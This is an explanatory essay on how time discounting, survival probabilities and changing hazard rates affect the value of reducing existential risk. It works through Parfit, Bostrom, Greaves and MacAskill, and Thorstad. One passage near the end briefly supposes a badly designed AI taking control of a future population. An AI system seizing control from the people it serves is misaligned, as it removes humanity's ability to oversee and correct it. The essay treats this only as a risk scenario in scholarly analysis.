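# How time discounting and changing risk levels affect the case for reducing existential risk

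## How discounting and survival odds enter the comparison

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The dangers researchers discuss most include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Asteroids and supervolcanoes add a much smaller natural risk. Philosophers and economists disagree by many orders of magnitude about how much a society should give up to make such a catastrophe less likely.

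A government or charitable funder that could spend money on reducing existential risk could instead speed up the arrival of a useful technology, such as a vaccine or a cheap source of energy, or pay for health care or cash grants for people alive today. The benefits come at different times. Aid to people now yields most of its direct benefit within decades. Faster technology yields its benefit between the new arrival date and the date the technology would have arrived anyway. A lower chance of extinction yields a benefit in every later year in which people exist who otherwise would not. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much those later years count, which depends on how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed and on how likely humanity is to survive to receive it.

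### The value of the future as a weighted sum

Economists usually put such options on one scale by adding up well-being over time. In the standard framework that Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, sets out, one takes the well-being of everyone alive at each date, multiplies it by a weight for that date, and sums over all dates. Where extinction is possible, each date also needs the probability that humanity lasts that long:

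V = ∫ D(t) · S(t) · u(t) dt, with t running from today to infinity.

Here V is the expected value of the future, u(t) is the total well-being of the people alive at date t, S(t) is the probability that humanity survives until t, and D(t) is the weight the evaluator gives that date. Years after extinction add nothing to V. Suppose total well-being a hundred years from now will be twice today's if humanity survives, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving until then, and the evaluator gives that date half weight. That year then adds 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 times as much to V as the present year.

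Each of the funder's options changes a different part of the formula. Work against extinction raises S(t) at every later date. A technology that arrives early raises u(t) for some years, and it may also lower S(t) if it is dangerous or raise S(t) if it is protective. Aid to people alive now raises u(t) at the nearest dates, when S(t) and D(t) are both close to 1.

The sum rests on ethical assumptions. It counts a unit of well-being equally whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one, which many philosophers reject. Greaves points out that the standard discussion also takes population size as given, and that anyone who uses the same sum to compare populations of different sizes accepts total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Extinction is the most extreme change in population size. Someone who counts only the interests of people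 who already exist can keep the formula but has to leave everyone not yet born out of u(t), and V then includes only the remaining lives of the present population.

### Why a later benefit might count for less

A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit's present value falls for each year of delay. At a constant 1% a year, a benefit a century away keeps about 37% of its value. At 3% it keeps 5%, and after two centuries only a quarter of 1%. Small differences in the rate therefore make a large difference to the value of distant benefits. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus reached opposite conclusions about how much the world should spend on slowing climate change, and Greaves attributes their disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates, 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus. A benefit a century away has about 37 times as much weight at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

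Such a rate can bundle together several quite separate reasons. One is that people will probably be richer. An extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, so a pound delivered to a wealthier generation does less good than a pound delivered now. The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, combines this effect with any preference for earlier well-being as such:

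discount rate on consumption = δ + ηg.

Here g is the yearly growth rate of average consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra pound if η = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2. Pure time preference, δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which the evaluator discounts well-being merely because it comes later.

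The rule follows from the weighted sum. Suppose a project takes some consumption from people today and returns a larger amount later. A pound is worth less at the later date because the weight on that date's well-being shrinks at the rate δ and the well-being that a pound buys shrinks at the rate ηg. The project therefore raises total value only if its yearly return exceeds δ + ηg. If g is 2% and η is 1, growth alone halves the value of a later pound in about 35 years. If people grow poorer instead, g is negative and a later pound buys more well-being.

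The Ramsey rule in this form leaves out the possibility that the benefit never arrives. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) describes a school of thought, from Ramsey (1928) to Stern (2007), that considers this possibility the only good reason to discount future well-being. The paper compares the risk of calamity to credit risk. A lender values a risky borrower's promise below its face amount because the borrower may default, not because the lender is impatient. On this view, the chance of calamity should be treated as one of the uncertainties about a project's benefits.

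Pure time preference is the part of the discount rate that isn't explained by growth or the chance of calamity. Under it, a pleasure or pain in 2126 counts for less than an equally intense, equally certain one in 2026. Philosophers and economists disagree sharply about whether that is defensible. A positive rate can also reflect ignorance. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) allows for one on the grounds that we know very little about the moral value of the distant future.

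Growth is no longer a reason to discount once an evaluator measures benefits directly in well-being, because the term ηg converts pounds into well-being. A year of good health, or the continuation of a life that would have ended, is already close to what has final value. It is not worth less when the person who enjoys it has a higher income, so it needs no correction for wealth. The remaining reasons to discount u(t) are δ, if the evaluator accepts it, and the chance that nobody will be alive then.

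HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the British government's official manual for judging public spending, sets a discount rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth (η = 1, g = 2%). It discounts health benefits at only 1.5% because it treats the growth term as irrelevant to them. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends dropping the separate health rate and converting health into money before discounting. If the money value of health rises by 2% a year, the review finds, the present value is materially the same.

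The Treasury's 1% covers more than extinction risk. Freeman and Groom explain that it mixes existential risk with individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified quantities. If it were all extinction risk, it would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century. They would keep the 1% but use it to compensate for the tendency of most projects to pay off least when the economy is doing badly. Their other changes would bring the standard rate to 3%, and the news outlet WDEZ reports that the Treasury has announced a cut to that level. The 0.1% a year in Stern's climate work does represent existential risk, according to Greaves, though tables of discount rates often list it as pure time preference. It amounts to a risk of about 9.5% per century.

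### The effective horizon

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If h stays the same forever, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−ht). A constant pure time preference gives later well-being a weight of e^(−δt). The product of the two is e^(−(δ + h)t), so the two rates simply add. If every future year holds the same well-being u as the present one, the whole endless series sums to

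V = u / (δ + h).

The effective horizon, 1/(δ + h), is the number of years of present value that an endless constant future is worth.

Estimates of existential risk usually come as a chance per century, r, which needs converting to a constant annual hazard rate, h. Surviving a century means surviving a hundred years in a row, so r = 1 − e^(−100h), and therefore h = −ln(1 − r)/100. A 20% risk per century gives h = 0.223% a year, slightly more than the 0.2% from simply dividing by a hundred. The gap is wider at higher risks, and a 50% risk per century gives 0.69% a year rather than 0.5%.

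With no pure time preference, a hazard of 0.223% gives an effective horizon of 1/0.00223, or about 448 years. Adding δ = 1% raises the combined rate to 1.223% and cuts the horizon to about 82 years. The same calculation for other rates, in years:

| Risk per century | Yearly hazard | Horizon, δ = 0 | Horizon, δ = 0.1% | Horizon, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693% | 144 | 126 | 59 |
| 20% | 0.223% | 448 | 309 | 82 |
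| 10% | 0.105% | 949 | 487 | 90 |
| 1% | 0.010% | 9,950 | 909 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | about 100,000 | 990 | 100 |

The horizon depends mostly on the larger of the two rates. For an evaluator with δ = 1%, it cannot exceed 100 years, however safe the world becomes, and a fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% per century adds only 18 years. For an evaluator with no pure time preference, the same fall multiplies the value of the future by more than 200. If both rates are zero, the sum has no finite value.

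The horizon also gives a first estimate of what risk reduction is worth. If a danger will strike either today or never, a programme that lowers its probability by one percentage point saves 1% of V. That equals about four and a half years of the world's present well-being if the horizon is 448 years, and about ten months if it is 82 years.

Pure time preference, δ, is a judgement about value, so no safety programme changes it. The hazard, h, enters the sum in the same way, but it is a fact about the world that the funder may be able to change. An official who includes a fixed allowance for catastrophe in the discount rate can still compare a railway with a hospital, because neither project changes the risk much. But the official cannot use that fixed rate to judge a programme against pandemics or nuclear war, because the programme's whole benefit is a lower h.

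*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models people who face a constant yearly risk of dying and a constant yearly risk of human extinction. A purely selfish person discounts at roughly the sum of the two, because either event ends that person's enjoyment. For someone who cares equally about descendants, births can offset ordinary deaths but not extinction, so in a population of constant size only the extinction risk remains in the discount rate. For a selfish evaluator, mortality can therefore have the same effect as time preference. A 1% yearly chance of dying, on top of a 0.223% hazard, produces the same 82-year horizon with δ at zero.

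### When the hazard changes

The formula u/(δ + h) holds only if both rates are constant. Putting today's hazard into it amounts to assuming persistent risk, meaning that existential risk stays at about its present level in every later century. If the hazard moves, survival depends on its accumulated total:

S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the sum of the hazard over all years up to t.

Suppose the hazard is 0.223% a year for one century, then drops permanently to 0.01% a year. *The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 forum essay on existential risk, assumes the same long-run rate. With δ = 0, the first century contributes about 90 years of present value, and an 80% chance of entering a period worth 10,000 years adds 8,000. The total is about 8,090 years, compared with 448 under persistent risk. The essay starts from a lower present risk, lets it fall gradually, and arrives at a similar expected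 span of 8,200 years. With δ = 1%, the same drop in hazard raises the horizon only from 82 years to 87. A belief that the world will become safe therefore matters far more to someone who does not discount later well-being than to someone who discounts it at 1%.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state that humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if the accumulated hazard over all future time is finite. Any constant hazard, however small, adds up to an infinite total, so catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. The hazard must therefore fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. If it starts at 0.223% a year and halves every century, the total is 0.32 and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.32), or 72%. If it instead falls to half its starting level after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so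 on, it still approaches zero, but the total grows without limit. The chance of surviving is then 36% for 10,000 years, 13% for a million years, and zero for all time.

V can be very large even if the chance of surviving forever is zero. In the example of slowly falling risk, the odds of survival shrink so gradually that the expected length of the future is infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set aside natural disasters, which would eventually end that future. They cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year, which on its own would leave an effective horizon of at least 870,000 years.

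### State risk and transition risk

How the hazard changes over time depends on its source. State risk accumulates for as long as the world remains in a given condition, such as being exposed to asteroids or possessing nuclear arsenals. The world incurs transition risk once, when it moves to a new technology or condition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes this distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and gives the creation of the first superintelligent AI as its main example of a transition. For Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state risk depends on the level of technology and transition risk on how fast technology is developed.

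In the formula, a state risk lowers S(t) every year, while a transition with a probability p of catastrophe multiplies S(t) by (1 − p) once. A transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe lowers the odds of survival as much as 47 years of state risk at 0.223% a year. Postponing the transition delays its danger, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that the state risks keep accumulating during the delay.

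An estimate such as "20% this century" could describe a state risk or a transition risk. If it is a state risk that stays at 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years. If it comes from a single transition with no danger afterwards, the chance is 80%, and the same holds for any later date.

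## The case for putting existential risk first: no discounting and a very long future

If we give later well-being full weight and expect humanity to last a very long time if it avoids catastrophe soon, V is enormous. A tiny improvement in the odds of survival is then worth more than almost anything else the same money could buy. Several philosophers have concluded that reducing existential risk should come before both faster technology and aid to people alive now.

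### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known statement of how bad extinction would be. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

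If only the deaths counted, most people would be right, because in a world of eight billion the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Parfit's reason is what could come afterwards. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. The descendants of the first war's survivors could still live through most of human history, whereas the second war leaves no survivors to have descendants.

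Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the loss of so much possible happiness. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would object to losing the highest achievements in these areas, which would come in future centuries.

Parfit assumes that the surviving 1% would recover. If they would die out within a few generations, the war that kills 99% is an existential catastrophe too, and most of the difference between the two wars disappears. He also ranks the outcomes without considering how likely they are or what it would cost to prevent them, so a funder can't decide from his argument alone whether to spend on safety or on speed.

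### What a year of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) compares safety with speed, starting with the case for settling space quickly. Stars are already giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. For every year that humanity delays settling space, a year's worth of those lives never happens.

Bostrom estimates how many lives are lost by delay in using the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10^13 stars. Using advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might draw 10^42 computing operations per second from each star. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 per second, so one star could run about 10^25 simulated human minds at once, and the whole supercluster about 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10^38 lives, or 10^36 a year.

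Many readers will doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, so Bostrom also gives a much lower estimate, based on 10 billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each year of delay in settling it would lose about 10^21 lives, or more than ten trillion every second. On either estimate, settling the supercluster one second sooner would create more lives than any ordinary charity could save. This seems to imply that a utilitarian should try to speed up technology above all else.

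### Where the 10 million years come from

Bostrom rejects that conclusion because a delay costs only some of the future's years, while an existential catastrophe costs all of them. Let T be the number of years for which the settled region could support people, and let w be the value of one such year. A delay of d years loses d × w. Raising the probability that settlement ever happens by Δp gains Δp × T × w. The two are equal when

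d = Δp × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and Δp is one percentage point, the break-even delay d is 10 million years. Bostrom therefore says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". The break-even delay is even longer if survival is uncertain, because a delay makes no difference in futures where humanity dies out before reaching the settled future. If humanity has a 50% chance of reaching it, the break-even delay doubles to 20 million years.

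The value of a year, w, cancels out of the formula. The ratio is the same whether a year of settled space holds 10^36 lives or 10^21, so a reader can reject Bostrom's claims about simulated minds and still arrive at the figure of 10 million years. The population estimates do matter when comparing existential risk reduction with helping people alive today, because the value of that help does not grow with the number of future lives.

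The ratio is much more sensitive to other assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how long a delay one percentage point is then worth. The last three rows assume an endless future of constant value and use the effective horizon instead of T.

| Assumption about the future | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Lasts a billion years, no pure time preference | 10 million years |
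| Lasts a million years, no pure time preference | 10,000 years |
| No further risk, δ = 0.1% | 10 years |
| No further risk, δ = 1% | 1 year |
| 20% risk in every century, no pure time preference | 4.5 years |

Even a very low rate of pure time preference reduces the ratio from millions of years to a decade. Bostrom remarks that delay would still be an enormous loss with some discounting. That may be true, but it does not keep the ratio in the millions of years.

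The last row depends on whether a risk reduction lasts. Bostrom counts changes in the probability that humanity eventually settles space, so his percentage point already accounts for every danger before then. But if other catastrophes are likely to follow, a programme that prevents one pandemic adds only a few centuries to humanity's future. Cutting the risk of that pandemic by one percentage point is then worth far less than raising the probability of settling space by one percentage point.

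Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. In 2013 he offered maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes this rule.

### What a hundred dollars buys

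Bostrom's argument shows how much it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, but it includes no estimate of what that would cost. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to supply such estimates in *The case for strong longtermism*. They defend the view that what matters most about present actions is their effect on the far future, which they define as roughly everything more than a century away.

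Their benchmark for helping people now is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. A programme to reduce existential risk has to beat that figure. Its expected benefit is the cut in risk multiplied by the expected number of future lives, so they need to estimate that number.

If humanity stays on Earth, lasts a million years like a typical mammal species, and has 10 billion lives per century, there will be 10^14 future lives. Settling the Solar System would raise the number to 10^27, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds to 10^45. Even at very low probabilities, the largest scenarios account for most of the expected number of future lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32 lives, while a 50% chance of imminent extinction only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their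 main estimate. They don't want the result to depend entirely on tiny chances of vast populations, so they repeat the calculation with a low estimate of 10^18 and a "restricted" estimate of 10^14. The restricted estimate gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

The table converts their assumptions into a total cut in risk for each programme and gives the expected lives gained per $100.

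| Programme | Cost | Cut in risk | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's past asteroid survey | $71 million | 1 in 2.8 billion | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

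The asteroid figures rest on the best evidence, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike. Greaves and MacAskill assume an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across would have a 1% chance of causing extinction if it hit Earth, and that early warning would let people cut that chance by a twentieth through deflection, shelters and food stores. For pandemics, they average the results of two published methods, which gives an extinction risk of 1 in 22,000 over the next century, and assume the spending would lower that risk by 1%. They leave out a third method, which produced a risk as high as 1 in 50, because they consider it flawed.

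The AI figures are largely judgement because, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge, no hard quantitative evidence exists. They report that experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI between 1% and 10%, but they use a deliberately low 0.1% for the coming century. They estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1% of that risk.

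On the main and low estimates, every programme in the table beats bednets. On the restricted estimate, which takes a modest view of humanity's future, the pandemic programme falls slightly short and further asteroid detection falls short by a factor of about 800. NASA's past survey still beats bednets by a factor of two, but that money is already spent. AI safety is the only programme still open to funders that beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000, so on this estimate the case for putting existential risk first depends on the programme whose effectiveness is hardest to measure.

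The pandemic programme matches the bednet benchmark if about 140 trillion future lives are at stake. The AI programme needs only 25 billion, roughly three times the number of people now alive. A sceptic about the AI estimate would therefore do better to question how much safety $1 billion buys than to argue that humanity will never leave Earth. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which the case fails. With 10^14 future lives, an AI risk of 0.001%, and a programme that removes only 0.001% of that risk, $100 achieves as much as saving 0.001 lives. They find those numbers unreasonable, but accept that others may disagree.

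Their figures also apply to extra spending at a time when little money was going to the problem. They write that in 2020 only one major foundation made the risks of superintelligent AI a key focus, and that it spent under $30 million a year. They call this neglect crucial to their argument. A funder today would need to redo the calculation with current spending and current estimates of the danger.

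Pure time preference weakens the result even where the margin looks widest. The restricted estimate assumes 10 billion lives per century. Discounting at 1% a year then gives the entire future the weight of about 10 billion present lives, and the AI programme achieves 0.01 lives per $100, less than half the bednet figure. At 0.1% a year, it achieves 0.1 lives per $100, still four times the bednet figure. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential" to their argument.

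### Whether the ratio is absurd as advice

Taken literally, Bostrom's ratio implies that humanity should postpone settling space for 10 million years, about two thousand times the length of recorded history, to make its eventual success one percentage point more likely. Few people would accept such a policy, and a critic can treat its implausibility as evidence that at least one of the assumptions behind the ratio is false.

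One reply, from Bostrom's paper, is that the delays people can actually cause are "years or decades", so nobody has to decide about a delay of 10 million years. The comparison also holds everything else fixed, whereas a real delay of that length would expose humanity to natural disasters throughout. At the upper limit for natural hazard that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, one in 870,000 a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting 10 million years.

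Shorter delays make the case less strange, but the trade-off between delay and risk stays the same. With a future of a billion years, a ten-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers existential risk by more than one in 100 million. No one can measure an effect that small, so in practice the decision depends on whether a delay would raise or lower total risk. If other dangers carry a yearly hazard of 0.223% and would end when the new technology arrives, waiting ten years adds about 2.2 percentage points of risk. A total utilitarian would then favour speed because it lowers risk.

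Another reply is that nobody should be certain enough of total utilitarianism to decide the matter on it alone. Bostrom addresses his conclusion to "standard utilitarians" and allows that it may or may not follow from views with other ethical elements. The force of this reply depends on how an evaluator combines the views. If the evaluator multiplies the stakes under each view by the probability that the view is right, the huge stakes under total utilitarianism can outweigh the rest even at a probability of 1%. If the evaluator instead gives each view a share of the budget, they can spend heavily on existential risk and still fund other priorities.

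The sums required may also be modest. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard case supports only "minimal longtermism", the claim that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should put significantly more resources into reducing risks from new technology. That could mean less than 2% of world output. Beyond that point, the best projects might already be funded, so bednets or similar aid might again do more good per dollar. If so, the argument wouldn't require most of the world's income, but this depends on how quickly returns to safety spending fall. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still hold if 10% of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

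### What the rival positions deny

A critic can accept that all future people count equally and still deny that the future is likely to be long. Greaves and MacAskill describe both extinction and survival as persistent states, which last a very long time once the world is in them. Extinction plainly is persistent. To argue that survival is too, they cite the typical lifespan of mammal species and the age of our own. Humans have existed for over 200,000 years, which implies an expected future of at least 87,000 more if only natural dangers count. Neither figure accounts for the dangers humanity creates for itself. If those dangers stay high century after century, survival is not persistent, and preventing a catastrophe now saves far less.

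Defenders of pure time preference think well-being a thousand years from now should count for less than well-being now. Even if the future is long and safe, as they may grant, this discounting shrinks the effective horizon from billions of years to centuries or decades.

People who hold a person-affecting view deny that the absence of future lives is a loss. Some of them still favour large spending on existential risk, because a catastrophe would kill people alive today, who would pay to be safer. Others put faster technological progress first. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone concerned with existing people should care more about speed, since those people need advanced medicine before they die of old age, and he developed this argument further in 2026.

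Greaves and MacAskill think the case of AI partly protects their argument from objections based on population ethics. If a badly designed AI took control but a large population lived on under it, preventing that outcome would improve the lives of people who would exist either way. This would be a benefit even on many views that don't treat extinction itself as bad. It would not be a benefit on the strict view that only people who already exist matter, because nearly everyone who would live under such an AI has yet to be born.

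## The case that continuing risk shrinks the value of the future

If every later century is as dangerous as this one, preventing a catastrophe now mostly buys time until the next.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, develops this point into a challenge that total utilitarians can't easily dismiss, because he counts all future people equally, uses no pure time preference and accepts that we should maximise expected value. He challenges the combination of two beliefs that are often held together, that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable and that the risk is very high. For illustration, he sets the risk at 20% per century. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by the same date. Thorstad argues that such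 high figures usually weaken the case for safety work, although most people would expect them to strengthen it.

### The Simple Model

His starting point is a model by Ord. An earlier version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), credits it jointly to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

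V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, V is only 4v. At 0.1%, it is 999v. (The effective horizon at 20% was slightly longer, 448 years, because it also counts the years before a catastrophe within the century in which it strikes.)

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, and v + V = v/r. The programme is therefore worth

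fr × v/r = fv.

This result does not depend on the risk r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of present well-being, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by more, but the expected future it protects is shorter in the same proportion. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one extra century.

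One century of the world's well-being is still worth a great deal. At 10 billion lives per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth a billion lives. But real programmes achieve much smaller cuts. A cut of one trillionth would be worth a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

The programmes that Greaves and MacAskill assessed fall between these extremes. With a persistent risk of 20%, surviving this century is worth v/r, or about 50 billion lives. The AI safety programme then saves 0.05 lives per $100, which cuts its lead over bednets from a factor of 4,000 to a factor of two. Bednets save almost 3,000 times as many lives per dollar as the pandemic programme. Persistent risk therefore removes the astronomical value of survival, but whether aid to people alive now saves more lives per dollar still depends on how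 much each programme reduces risk for the money.

### Relative and absolute cuts

Halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk, because it removes ten percentage points rather than one. If we instead compare cuts of the same number of percentage points, a cut of f is worth fv/r. A cut of 0.1 points is then worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only a hundredth as much, 0.005v, when the risk is 20%.

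Whether it is better to measure a reduction in risk as a share of the risk or in percentage points depends on how a programme works. A laboratory rule that prevents one leak in ten removes a tenth of the danger from leaks, however large that danger is. Preventing asteroid strikes takes roughly the same number of percentage points off total risk at any level of other dangers. Cost also matters, because the first points may be cheaper to remove when the risk is high. If each point costs half as much when the risk is twice as high, a given budget again buys the same value at every level of risk.

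### If later centuries are worth more

The Simple Model gives every century the same value, but later centuries may have larger populations and better lives. Dropping that assumption changes how valuable the future would be if humanity survives this century, but a cut in this century's risk is still worth fr times that value.

If value grows linearly, so that the Nth century is worth N times v, a cut is worth fv/r. With quadratic growth, where the Nth century is worth N² times v, it is worth fv(2 − r)/r². With cubic growth it is worth fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³. *High Risk, Low Reward* gives these values for a 10% relative cut:

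| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises the value of the cut at every level of risk, but by far more when the risk is low. Raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% divides the value of the cut by 100 under linear growth, by about 11,000 under quadratic growth and by more than a million under cubic growth. Faster growth places more of the total value in distant centuries, which a high-risk world is unlikely to reach.

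Cubic growth has some physical basis, because if humanity settled space in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it occupied would grow with the cube of time. The resulting figure of 60.5v is substantial. It means that cutting risk by two percentage points is worth about six thousand years of the present world's well-being. Thorstad replies that a population would have to be unusually intent on expansion to keep this up for many centuries, and that expansion would have to begin soon. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving the next thousand years, so growth that starts only then loses about nine-tenths of its value.

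The model breaks down if value grows exponentially at a fast enough rate. If risk is 20% per century, growth of more than 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year, outpaces the falling odds of survival and V becomes infinite. With growth of 20% per century, the 10% cut is still worth only 0.6v. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. Average income now grows by around 2.1% a year, and at that rate it would exceed $10^100 per person within 110 centuries. Well-being also doesn't rise in proportion to money.

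Even temporary growth affects the result. If value grows by 1% a year for five centuries and then levels off, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth about 5.5v. That is 55 times the Simple Model's figure, though still far below the values that Bostrom's argument suggests.

### Cutting risk in every century

A treaty or safety institution could keep working long after its founders die, so it may be wrong to count only this century's risk. On the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth Nv, because it guarantees N more centuries without changing the value of the future that follows them. An institution that made the world perfectly safe for 300 years would be worth 3v.

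A cut by a fraction f in every century, forever, is worth

(v/r) × f/(1 − f).

If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by 10% is worth five-ninths of v, because the remaining 18% risk leaves the future only slightly longer. A permanent 90% cut is worth 45v and a 99% cut is worth 495v, so most of the value comes from removing nearly all the risk. Thorstad knows of no proposed programme that could permanently eliminate the risk, and he doubts that an institution founded today could still affect risk millions of years from now.

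### A short time of perils

Risk might also fall for reasons that have little to do with today's programmes. If the time of perils hypothesis is right, a programme only has to help humanity survive until the world becomes safe. Thorstad regards this hypothesis as the best way to maintain both that present risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value.

Let r be the risk in each of N perilous centuries, beginning with this one, and let q be the much lower risk in every century after that. Once humanity reaches the safe period, its future is worth V_safe = v(1 − q)/q.

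A cut in this century's risk by a fraction f again adds fr to the chance of surviving the century. Those who survive have a future in two parts:

- The perilous centuries, including this one, are worth v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r.
- The safe period is worth V_safe, and they reach it with probability (1 − r)^(N − 1).

Multiplying both parts by fr gives the value of the cut:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_safe.

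The first term can never exceed fv, so any large value has to come from the second. With a risk of 20% during the peril, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth:

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The peril has to be short because humanity has only an 80% chance of surviving each additional century. If it lasts two centuries, those who survive this century have an 80% chance of reaching safety. If it lasts ten, they have a 13% chance, and if it lasts fifty, about 1 in 56,000. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly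 die before the year ends, whatever precautions they take today, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Later risk has to be very low because it limits how much the safe period is worth. At 1% per century, that period is worth 99v, and a 10% cut in today's risk is worth only 1.6v even if the peril ends after two centuries. At 0.01%, the safe period is worth almost 10,000v. The perilous period also has to be short, because even a very safe future adds almost nothing if fifty perilous centuries come first.

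The formula also shows when a high estimate of present risk strengthens the case for safety. The factor r(1 − r)^(N − 1) increases with r until r = 1/N, then decreases. If the peril lasts two centuries, a proportional cut becomes more valuable as the estimated risk rises, up to 50% per century. If it lasts fifty centuries, the value peaks at a risk of about 2%. High risk therefore undermines the case for safety only if it lasts long enough. The estimates from Ord and the Oxford conference cover only this century, so they do not imply a 20% risk in later centuries.

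Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon, although he leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might cause this. A reader who is unsure whether he is right can't just adopt the Simple Model, because even a modest chance of a short period of peril may contribute most of the expected value.

### How published estimates change

A companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), applies similar reasoning to well-known calculations. The alleged mistakes concern cumulative risk, background risk and population. The journal *Ethics* published the paper a year later as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

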